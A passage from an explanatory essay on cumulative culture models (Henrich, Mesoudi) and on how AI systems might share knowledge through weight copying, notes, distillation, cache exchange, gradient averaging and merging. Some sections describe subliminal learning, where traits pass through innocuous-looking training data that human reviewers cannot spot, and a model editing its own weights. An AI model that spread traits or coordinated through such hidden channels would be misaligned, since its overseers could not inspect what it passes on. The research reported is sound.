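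The advantage could be very small. With the settings that produced the straightest final routes, pairs with newcomers reached an efficiency of 0.945, where 1 is a straight line, compared with 0.941 for fixed pairs and 0.931 for solo travellers. A straight route cannot be improved further. Dalmaijer calls this accumulation rudimentary and accepts that human culture, which keeps adding new kinds of things to improve, may need much better copying. The later published version, *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, drops "cumulative culture" from its title and acknowledges that one could argue its "innovation" is unlike human innovation. The simulation is a good counterexample to the claim that all accumulation needs high-fidelity copying, but it provides little evidence about science or engineering.

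### A thousand learners or a million

The best-known model of how population size affects culture comes from Henrich's 2004 paper on Tasmania, in which he tried to explain how people could lose useful skills without becoming less clever. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had almost all of these plus hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools for at least 15,000 years, but these became rarer and cruder and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

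Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making nets, in a population of N learners. Each new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. The copying loss, *a*, is the amount by which a learner most often falls short of the expert. The spread, *b*, is how much learners' attempts vary. (These letters are unrelated to those in the Cultural Brain Hypothesis.) Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The change in average skill then follows in three steps.

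1. On a Gumbel curve, the average person is 0.577b above the peak, and the best of N people is expected to be b(0.577 + ln N) above it. The expert is therefore ahead of the average by b × ln N. (The natural logarithm, ln N, rises by about 2.3 every time N grows tenfold.)
2. A learner's most common result is *a* below the expert. The long tail of lucky results pulls the average up, so the average learner falls short by a − 0.577b.
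3. The new average is the expert's skill minus this shortfall. Average skill therefore changes by b × ln N − (a − 0.577b), which is the same as **−a + b(0.577 + ln N)**.

A society keeps improving at a skill when the second term is larger than *a*, and gradually loses it when *a* is larger. Suppose a difficult skill has a copying loss of 8b. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.9b per generation. With 800, Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, it falls by about 0.7b. An easier skill with a loss of 4b would still improve by about 3.3b with 800 learners. This matches the broad pattern in Tasmania, where bone tools disappeared while stone tools got slightly better.

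The table applies the same formula to much larger populations. Each number is the change in average skill per generation, in units of b.

| Copying loss | 1,000 learners | 1,000,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 4b | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| 7b | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 10b | −2.5 | 4.4 |

If nothing is lost in copying, having a thousand times as many learners less than doubles the gain, because the best of a million attempts is only somewhat better than the best of a thousand. Patel's AI firm would benefit from its enormous size, but far less than proportionally.

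Removing copying loss can matter far more. When the loss is 7b, a thousand learners barely improve, and perfect copying would make them improve about 15 times as fast. When the loss is only 1b, perfect copying would speed them up by about 15%. Perfect copying therefore helps most with skills that people struggle to pass on. More learners can partly make up for copying loss, so adding them helps much more in the bottom rows of the table than in the top one.

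Henrich points out that perfect replication would make both *a* and *b* zero, because every learner would match the expert's skill exactly. The formula then gives a gain of zero, since everybody catches up with the expert once and nobody improves after that. People avoid this without trying, because some of their copying mistakes turn out to be improvements. AI systems that copied perfectly would need another source of variation, such as experiments that each instance runs after it has been copied. The 7.5*b* and 14.4*b* in the top row of the table apply only if they have one, and *b* then measures how much the results of those experiments vary.

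The formula also assumes learners vary independently. A million instances that all tried the same thousand ideas would gain 7.5b, not 14.4b. Another assumption is that learners can tell who is best, which is easier for making arrows than for business strategy. Henrich partly relaxes this assumption by letting some learners copy their parents instead. If only half of them copy the expert, change is half as fast, but the number of learners needed to avoid losing the skill stays the same. Finally, skill in the model has no upper limit, and each improvement is as easy to find as the last.

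Henrich's model also assumes that every learner can reach the expert, wherever the expert lives. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, instead gave learners realistically small social networks and found that total population then had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions. The size of each learner's network and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. AI systems could fit Henrich's assumption better than people do, since a company can easily send a file to a million machines, wherever they are.

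The logarithm, however, comes from one particular model, in which people try to beat the best version of a single skill. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which separate populations develop different innovations and then combine them. In that model, small changes in population size have disproportionate effects on the number of traits a society can hold. The two results concern different quantities, so they can both be right. If AI progress comes mainly from combining ideas across fields, there is some reason to expect large numbers of AI systems to add more than Henrich's formula suggests.

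### Did larger populations really have better tools?

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the idea that population size explains the archaeological record. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no data suggesting that modern human behaviour emerged during a period of population growth, and concluded that the Tasmanian record itself conflicts with the models' predictions.

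Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Henrich draws on a survey of food-getting tools among 23 groups of hunter-gatherers, in which the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi. About 5,500 Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia, and they too had little contact with the mainland. The people of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder than Tasmania, stayed in touch with larger groups to the north and had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn canoes. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups.

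Among hunter-gatherers, however, several surveys have found that the risk of running short of resources predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review by Collard's team, which counted more than two-thirds of all tests as failing to support the population hypothesis.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that Collard's negative tests measured the wrong population. The relevant population in the theory is everyone who shares information, and members of a small group that often meets its neighbours may learn from far more people than belong to the group. This is a reasonable reading of the model, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because researchers can rarely measure who learned from whom in prehistory.

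Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, and their results support the theory more. Researchers have asked chains of participants to improve paper aeroplanes, hand-axes, baskets and solutions to puzzles, with each participant building on the work of earlier ones. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of this work, reports that improvements were more likely to accumulate when participants could teach or talk, and in larger or partially connected groups. However, these short experiments may not reflect how toolmaking developed over thousands of years.

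Researchers also disagree about what counts as complex. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size plays a much smaller role when the models use economist Herbert Simon's definition, in which complexity depends on how the parts of a system interact. For example, a change to one part of an engine may make another part work worse, so improvements don't simply add up.

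The dispute is heated, but it matters less for AI than one might expect. If the critics are right, the AI argument loses some of the benefit of large numbers, but in Henrich's model that benefit is already less than a doubling when copying is perfect. The critics can still accept that people lose skills in transmission and that teaching takes years.

### The cost of catching up

Henrich's formula gives the gain per generation, so the length of a generation matters as much as the size of the gain. Human generations last decades, partly because learning what the previous generation knew takes so long. An AI firm that copied its best instance every month would go through 300 rounds in 25 years. Each round would probably achieve less than a human lifetime of practice, because some experiments take more than a month, but shorter rounds could still easily matter more than a thousandfold increase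 in population.

Teaching time may also limit how much a society can ever know. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) changes Henrich's model so that the copying loss grows with the amount of skill there is to learn. Skill then rises until the loss cancels out the gain from copying the best person, and levels off. If each unit of accumulated skill adds a loss of *a* and there are N learners, the ceiling is b(0.577 + ln N)/a. The ceiling doubles if *a* is halved and disappears if there is no loss, but it less than doubles if the number of learners grows from a thousand to a million.

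Mesoudi also built a more detailed model in which each learner has a fixed amount of effort to use over its lifetime. In one version, that amount is 1,000 units, learning an existing trait takes five, and each attempt to discover a new one takes ten. Roughly half of the possible discoveries are worthless. Learners must acquire traits in order, just as people learn algebra before calculus, and they study what is already known before they try anything new.

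Members of the first generation have nothing to study, so each can make 100 attempts and discover about 50 traits. Members of a later generation that inherits 100 traits spend half their budget learning them and have 50 attempts left each. At 200 traits, learning takes the whole budget and discovery stops. A larger population helps at first, because somebody is more likely to find the best version of each trait. But the model has only 100 possible versions of each trait, and when learners could pick the best ones from the whole population, increasing it beyond about 100 people made no difference.

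Real education seems to follow this pattern in mathematics. British students learn arithmetic (from around 2000 BC) at ages five to seven, calculus (from the 1680s) at 16 to 18, and measure theory (from around 1900) at master's level, at 22 or later. Mesoudi found nothing on the master's syllabus discovered much after 1900, so a student who wants to contribute something new still has more than a century of later work to catch up on.

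The economist Benjamin Jones has called this the burden of knowledge. Mesoudi describes Jones's study of 294 Nobel prize winners and notable inventors, which found that the most likely age for a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Longer lives don't explain the change, because productivity after 40 declined in much the same way in both years. The difference was at the start of careers. Nobel winners also received their doctorates about four years later on average. This is much better evidence than Patel gave for his tentative claim that top achievers are getting older.

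In reality, people can get around the model's ceiling by specialising. Nobody learns even all of mathematics, but a team can know far more than any of its members. Mesoudi acknowledges that his model follows a single line of knowledge and leaves out combinations between different lines. But a chemist and a historian who could solve a problem together may never meet, or may not understand each other. Patel's idea of giving one model a doctorate in every field is most persuasive here, because its copies could look for combinations that no human team would have the training to notice.

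Making information easier to copy doesn't remove the burden of learning it. Kling suggests that writing may have contributed to the rise of agriculture and printing to the industrial revolution, since both improved copying. The dates don't fit especially well, because people farmed for thousands of years before anyone wrote, and about three centuries separated Gutenberg's press from the first steam-powered factories. A printed book copies words almost perfectly, but every reader still has to spend months learning what is in it. Copying a trained model would skip that stage for everything the model had already learned.

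One simulation result gives a reason not to assume that free learning is always better. In *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, learning costs usually reduced the accumulation of traits in large or connected populations. But when selection was strongest and groups interacted, populations with learning costs ended up with significantly more traits, which surprised the researchers. This may be because a cost discourages learners from collecting traits that aren't worth having.

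Mesoudi's model excludes free teaching. He required both learning and discovery to take at least one unit of effort, because otherwise accumulation would continue to infinity. If learning took no effort but each attempt at discovery still took ten units, every generation could make 100 attempts and add about 50 traits, however much its predecessors knew. Knowledge would grow without limit, but no faster in later generations than in the first.

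Discovery speeds up only if existing knowledge makes further discovery easier. When Mesoudi let the effort needed for learning and discovery both fall as knowledge accumulated, progress began slowly, rose rapidly and levelled off only when the effort reached its minimum. Reducing the effort of discovery brought on the rapid phase sooner than reducing the effort of learning by the same amount. His example is chemistry, where researchers who find a reaction that produces one new substance can often use it to make many more.

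## What can one AI system pass on to another?

The models of human culture reduce transmission to one or two numbers, such as the chance that an apprentice learns a recipe. AI systems can pass something on in at least five ways, some of which transmit much more than others.

| Channel | What passes | What is lost | Main cost | What the two systems must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Everything the model learned in training | Nothing | Storage and minutes of network time | Nothing, because the receiver becomes the same model |
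| Handing over context | All the text an instance has worked with | Nothing, if the receiver is a copy | Processing and memory at the receiving end | A language, or the same weights for identical results |
| Written notes | A summary | Whatever the writer leaves out | Writing and reading | A language |
| Distillation | Behaviour on a set of examples | Whatever the examples don't cover | Producing examples and training on them | Nothing for text, a vocabulary for probabilities |
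| Internal states | Numbers the model computes as it works | Little between copies, often a lot otherwise | Memory, and sometimes a trained converter | The same weights, a matching design or a converter |

### Copying a finished model

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills a file of two trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each parameter takes two bytes. A network link that carries 100 billion bits a second could transfer the file in 160 seconds. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because disks and software rarely match a link's top speed.

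Speech carries information much more slowly. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how much information speech carries in 17 languages. Ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), and the researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. Spanish speakers say more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information. Speech in all the languages carried roughly 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading out the 16 trillion bits would take about 13,000 years without a break.

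The copy is also exact, which a simple checksum can confirm. The receiving machine needs suitable hardware and software, but no prior knowledge. Strictly speaking, though, no model has learned anything. If the machine already held a different model with its own skills, loading the new file would replace that model rather than teach it.

### Hinton's argument, and why bits aren't knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton wrote in 2023 that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but this lets the same model run on physically different machines. He calls such a model immortal. An analog computer could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own components, as a brain does, but what it learned would work only on that hardware and would be lost when that hardware failed. A newer analog computer could learn to mimic the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow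 and painful process".

Hinton has estimated in talks how much more information digital copies can share than people can. In a clip transcribed as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weight changes. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his lecture at Queen's University, reports his estimate that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits and quotes him as saying that digital copies share information "billions of times more efficiently" than people do. A trillion bits is equivalent to ten billion such sentences, which is consistent with that claim.

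This comparison is about right for capacity, but the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much knowledge is passed on. A file of two trillion random bytes takes as long to send as the model and is useless. Sending the model a second time doubles the number of bits but adds no knowledge. When copies average their weight changes, they exchange a number for every connection, no matter how little they learned from the new data.

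Short messages can also be very useful. If a baker tells an apprentice that the oven runs hot, the message is about 24 bits long, on Hinton's estimate of six bits per word, and it could save every loaf, because the apprentice already knows what to do about a hot oven. The figure of 39 bits a second is also a poor guide to how much a listener learns, because it measures how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before.

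In an interview with Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this as a sign that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. If he is right that chatbots know more, knowledge per connection can differ by a factor of more than 100, so counting connections is a poor way to measure what one system has given another.

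### What each copy costs to run

An AI population can't grow without limit, though Patel and others write as though it could. Copying a trained system adds new workers without training each one, but every running copy still needs computing power, memory and electricity.

Instances can share some of this. A server can load one set of weights and use it for many conversations at once. Each instance still needs its own memory for its context, because a language model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read and looks them up again when it produces later tokens. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, or KV cache. The dimensions that Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, gives for Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about eight billion parameters, show how quickly it grows:

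- The model has 36 layers, each with 8 heads that store 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value.
- That makes 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at two bytes each.
- An instance with 100,000 tokens in its context therefore needs about 14.7 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 16 gigabytes for the weights themselves.

A million such instances would need about 184,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold their contexts. Engineers can shrink the cache by compressing it or keeping contexts short, but they can't eliminate it.

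Computing power is the other limit. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. A trillion-parameter model that writes 50 tokens a second would do 100 trillion operations a second, and a million instances would keep 100,000 chips busy if each chip could sustain a million billion. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to run by roughly the same fraction.)

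### Passing on something an instance has just learned

Suppose an instance spends a day working on a company's software and discovers that the billing system rounds refunds in the wrong direction. The discovery is in the instance's context, so a copy of the weights would not include it, and the company would have to pass it on to other instances some other way.

An AI system could pass on its whole context. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) estimates that a single token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, so a transcript of 100,000 tokens comes to about 200 kilobytes, less than most photos. If the receiver is a copy of the same model, it has the same weights, so reading the transcript gives it the same internal states as the sender, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. People have no equivalent, since reading a colleague's diary doesn't reproduce the colleague's state of mind.

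Passing on a full transcript is as close as AI systems come to copying an experience exactly. But the receiver has to process all of it, including every dead end, and keeping it in memory takes up room the receiver needs for its own work. A different model can read the same transcript but may draw different conclusions.

A written note is usually more practical. A note such as "Billing rounds refunds the wrong way" takes a moment to read, and any model that understands English can use it. People can read it too, which Liu considers the decisive advantage of text for debugging, safety reviews and human oversight.

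A note from one AI system to another can omit the writer's doubts, the alternatives it considered and the cues that first made it suspicious. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coding model that tells a writing model where to insert some content. The instruction is ambiguous, and the writing model puts the content in the wrong place. Notes work well for passing on a fact about refunds but poorly for passing on a biologist's ability to recognise macrophages. AI systems that leave each other notes face much the same limits as people, although they write and read far faster.

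### Training on another model's outputs

To get a lesson into another model's weights, developers have to train that model. In distillation, a teacher model answers many prompts, and training adjusts a student model until it gives similar answers.

The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, or from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. The summary of Hinton's lecture explains why those probabilities help. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, naming the right one conveys at most about 15 bits. The full list also shows how the teacher ranks the wrong tokens, and even very small probabilities are informative. For example, a student can learn from these probabilities that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot, even if no one states it.

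The two models in distillation can differ in size and design. A student can train on text from any teacher, although comparing their probabilities directly requires a common vocabulary. But the student learns only what the teacher's examples show, and a small student may not have room for everything a large teacher has learned. Someone also has to choose the prompts, run the teacher on them and pay for the training, which is far too much work for passing on one fact about refunds.

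Training takes fewer computing resources, and its results are easier to share, when the models start from the same weights. A common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the corrected table is **W₀ + (α/r)BA**, where B and A are thin tables, r is the rank (how thin they are) and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many.

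After one copy of a model is trained, its owner can transfer the resulting weight changes exactly to any other copy, which can use them immediately. This is the closest current equivalent to the skill modules that Sotala imagined in 2012. But the changes work only in models with the same starting weights, and somebody must first turn the experience into training examples.

### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

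Training can also transmit things that nobody put in the examples. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 under the name subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
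3. They train a student on the remaining 10,000 or so answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

A student model trained on numbers produced by a teacher that prefers cats sometimes says it prefers cats too. In the original experiments, the teacher and student started from the same weights, and the effect generally failed between unrelated models. A plausible explanation is that a slight preference for cats also shifts which numbers the teacher produces, and training a student with the same starting weights on those numbers shifts its preference too.

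Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It was strongest when the LoRA correction had rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 with its default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4%, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. When a prompt told the model that it was ChatGPT during both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9% at rank 8, but it fell to 0.9% when the researchers switched the same student back to the default prompt.

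They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This explanation fits the small open models they studied, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the explanation applies to those models.

For the argument about AI culture, the effect matters more as a way for traits to spread by accident than as a way to teach them deliberately. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, and the effect would be a bad way to teach a skill because it fails when someone changes the system prompt. But a person who reviewed the training data would see only numbers, whereas a parent can at least hear which swear words a child is picking up.

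### Exchanging internal states

Text conveys only a small part of what goes on inside a model. Liu's review of 18 methods of direct exchange published up to July 2026 compares the 15 to 17 bits in a token with the more than 40,000 bits needed to store a model's internal state at a single position in a text. That state can include alternatives and the probability the model gave each one, most of which is lost when the model outputs a word. Patel suggested that AIs could swap such "brain states" instead of talking.

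Passing on internal state works best between copies of the same model. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), copies of one model worked as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each passed the next its KV cache, the model's stored working state, which included reasoning steps it never put into words. These teams were up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives, which included single models and teams that exchanged text. Compared with the text teams alone, they produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast, but the gain in accuracy could be small. On one set of science questions, they scored between 0.3 percentage points lower and 2.2 points higher, depending on the size of the model. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also builds its team of four from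 a single model.

Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless. They prove that the receiver behaves just as it would if it had been given the sender's outputs directly. This also means that a copy of the model can get nothing from the cache of an ordinary text that it couldn't get from the text itself. In Qwen3-8B the cache holds about 1.2 million bits for each token, compared with about 16 for the token itself, but for another instance of Qwen3-8B the main difference between receiving the cache and receiving the text is the time saved on reading.

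Only the unspoken reasoning can add something new. Zou and colleagues calculate that, for this model, a step of it could in theory be 377 times as efficient as text. But they assume that the text would have to reproduce the entire internal state, and most tasks presumably need only a little of it.

Passing a cache between different models requires some kind of conversion. Fu and colleagues trained a separate network, called a fuser, to convert one model's cache and blend it with another's. With a very small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, this beat passing text by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points on average, depending on the sender, and was usually faster. When they replaced the receiver's own cache with the converted one instead of blending the two, accuracy fell to 21%, no better than guessing.

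In a control experiment, the sender was another copy of the receiver. This still produced 71% to 88% of the full method's improvement over just training the receiver on the same data, depending on the test. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require a second model with different knowledge.

Khare's experiments, published in October 2026, combined two models' caches without a trained fuser. This was possible because some Qwen3 models of different sizes have caches of exactly the same shape, so the caches can be averaged number by number. On a set of school science questions, the four-billion-parameter model scored 87.0% alone and 83.5% when its cache was replaced with the larger model's. With a blend of 60% of the larger model's cache and 40% of its own, it scored 91.7%, slightly better than the larger model alone.

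In the other direction, swapping in the smaller model's cache reduced the larger model's score to 39.2%. Blending helped the larger model a little, but a one-sentence written hint from the smaller model helped more on all four tests. Blending did save time. When the larger model was the sender, the receiver began its answer after 0.12 seconds rather than 1.47, and the whole answer took 2.6 seconds rather than 3.9.

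Better scores don't prove that the receiver used what the sender had worked out. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by replacing the sender's message with one it had produced for a different question. On competition mathematics, Zou and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message was about the wrong problem. For an eight-billion-parameter model, 8.1 of the 10 points gained remained. The samples were small (60 and 40 problems), so the exact split is uncertain, but a good part of the gain apparently came from having any message at all, perhaps because it gave the model a useful format or led it to work differently.

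In the experiments by Zou, Fu and Khare, both the sender and the receiver had access to the question. The sender could contribute a better interpretation of it, but had no extra experience to pass on, such as the day spent with the billing system. For lessons from that kind of experience, text has so far had an advantage over internal states because it still works after the company replaces the model.

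## Can many instances pool what they learn?

Combining what a thousand colleagues learned in a day is much harder than telling one colleague about a fault. Suppose a company has 1,000 instances working for different customers. By evening, one has found that a billing system rounds refunds the wrong way, another has learned to recognise macrophages on one laboratory's slides, and 300 have separately noticed the same quirk in a spreadsheet program. Pooling would give every instance all of these lessons by the next morning. Developers can try to do this by averaging gradients during training, merging the weights of copies trained separately, or keeping notes that every instance can read.

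### Averaging gradients

During training, a model makes predictions and the training software measures how wrong they were. The software then uses the errors to compute a gradient, which amounts to a proposed change for every weight. Many instances of the model can share this work.

1. All the instances start with the same weights.
2. Each one processes different examples and computes its own gradient.
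3. The instances average their gradients, number by number.
4. Each applies the same small update, **w − η(g₁ + … + g_N)/N**, where w is a weight, g₁ to g_N are the N instances' gradients for it, and η sets the size of the step. (The minus sign is there because a gradient points towards more error.)
5. All the instances have identical weights again, and the next round begins.

Say a weight is 1.0 and the learning rate η is 0.1. If one instance's examples give a gradient of −4 and another's give −2, the average is −3 and both instances move the weight to 1.3.

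When every instance handles the same number of examples, the average of their gradients is the gradient that one instance would have computed from all the examples together. A thousand instances that train this way therefore learn as one instance would with a thousand times as much data per step. Hinton described this kind of sharing.

To stay synchronized, though, the instances have to exchange a number for each weight in every round. For a trillion-parameter model, each exchange would take 160 seconds on the network link from the earlier example, so 100,000 rounds would take 185 days for the exchanges alone. Developers therefore usually train on machines that are close together and have much faster connections.

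Adding instances also brings diminishing returns. A gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the model's weights, and averaging N independent estimates reduces the noise by a factor of √N. A hundred times as many instances make the estimate only ten times as precise, and once it is precise enough, more instances barely improve each update to the weights.

Instances at work face a more basic problem, because computing a gradient requires a measure of error. Training data supplies one by including the next word or an answer that software can check. A customer who closes the chat window provides neither, so somebody must first decide what the instance should have done.

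### Merging copies that trained apart

Merging requires much less coordination. Each copy starts from the same model, trains on its own for as long as it likes, and sends back its weights once. If θ₀ is the starting model's list of weights and θ₁ to θ_N are the trained copies', the merged model is

**θ_merged = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (θ_N − θ₀)]**

Each bracket is the change one copy made, and λ scales their sum. Setting λ to 1 adds every change in full, while setting it to 1/N averages them.

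The table shows two copies of a model with only two weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Copy A, trained on refunds | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Copy B, trained on slides | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Change made by A | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Change made by B | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Merged, λ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Merged, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The changes to weight 1 cancel, so the merged model has the original value for that weight. If both skills depended on it, the merged model has lost both, and no value of λ can restore them. If A had changed only weight 1 and B only weight 2, adding the changes would have kept both in full. Merging is therefore safest when different lessons affect different weights.

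Merging also gets harder with more copies. Averaging the changes from 1,000 copies would shrink the refund lesson, which only one copy learned, to a thousandth of its strength. Adding the changes in full would preserve that lesson, but the 300 copies that noticed the same spreadsheet quirk could together push the same weights 300 times too far. Because no single λ suits both lessons, a developer could group similar changes before merging them, but would first need to know which ones represent the same lesson.

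Changes to different weights can also interfere. Suppose a model's output is weight 1 multiplied by weight 2, both start at 1, and the right answer is 2. Copy A reaches it by doubling weight 1, and copy B by doubling weight 2. Adding both changes gives 2 × 2 = 4. Averaging them gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is closer but still wrong. Copies that average gradients mostly avoid this problem because they recompute the error after every small step. Developers can compromise by letting copies train separately for a few hundred steps, averaging their weights, and starting again from the result.

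A model's weights can be changed without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. Eight reported sessions produced three edits, and the model withdrew its attempt in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4 points. But every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Merging these two edits might raise accuracy by up to 10.6 points, or by much less if they improved the same answers or changed the same weights in different directions.

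### How a new lesson erases an old one

A company that pooled its instances' lessons every night would have to update the same model hundreds of times a year. Continual learning matters here because an update is of little use if it erases what the model learned from earlier ones. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights can again show how this happens. Suppose it answers refund questions correctly when its weights add up to 2, and slide questions correctly when weight 1 equals 3. Training on refunds, starting from (0, 0), takes the weights to (1, 1). Training on slides then raises weight 1 to 3 and leaves weight 2 at 1, because weight 2 has no effect on the slide answers. The weights now add up to 4, so the refund answers are wrong. The weights (3, −1) would have given correct answers on both subjects, and training on both sets of examples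 together would have reached them.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into each new round of training. This becomes more expensive as old examples accumulate, and developers sometimes no longer have them or have no right to keep them.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from a team at UC Berkeley, measures forgetting by testing a model on every subject after each stage of training. The score for each subject is the model's accuracy at the end of training minus its accuracy just after studying that subject, and the overall score is the average over all subjects except the last. For example, a model that scored 80% on refunds just after studying them and 55% at the end has a score of −25 points for that subject.

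The team compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, the small open model from the earlier memory calculation, and gave each method the same computing budget within a test. Some methods changed the model's weights, while others rewrote only its instructions or notes. In self-distillation, the model trained on new material with an earlier version of itself as a teacher, which discouraged its answers from drifting.

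| What changed between stages | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation finished at or above the untrained model's scores on all three | One rewritten prompt improved a lot on finance, then lost nearly all of the gain after biology |
| Some facts in monthly copies of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, gained up to 6.2 points | Self-distillation's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
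| Company filings from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years | Reinforcement learning and rewritten prompts got worse on later years |
| An email app, altered by the model's own earlier actions | Written guidance and further training both helped | Success fell close to zero on chains of ten steps |

No method worked in every case. Self-distillation pulls a model towards its earlier answers, which protected what it knew about old subjects as it learned new ones. But when facts changed, the same pull preserved outdated beliefs and damaged correct ones. The prompt that helped the model learn the most new facts also reduced its accuracy on unchanged ones. Apart from the written guidance for the email app, which the team tested on the larger Qwen-32B, these results come from one small model that did not use extended reasoning.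 The team warns that larger models may behave differently.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging but narrower. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model turns new events into practice news stories, questions and answers for training another. The researchers invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so no model could already know about them. After training with Synapse, the model Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for an alternative method. It was sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and an ordinary database search did better on those. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a continuous stream of real news.

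Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas he and his collaborators have developed. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they probably know the problem well but also have an incentive to sound confident.

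According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), the reasoning models that companies use don't keep learning from the organisation around them, and staff have to guide them repeatedly, as if they were new employees. The article profiles a start-up that sells a separate model to address this. That model learns how an organisation works and improves prompts before they reach the main model. The start-up's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks the problem is mainly how companies design and deploy AI systems, not necessarily a fundamental limit of the models.

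### Notes that every instance can read

Keeping lessons outside the weights avoids overwriting them. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) also argues that updating weights is too slow and expensive for learning on the fly, and that models use knowledge in their weights less flexibly than knowledge in their context. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may fail to say who Aristotle's teacher was, but it can easily answer if the sentence is in its context. The researchers work for Kioxia, which makes flash memory and would sell more of it if AI systems stored everything.

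A shared memory typically works like this:

1. An instance finishes a task and saves a note or the full transcript.
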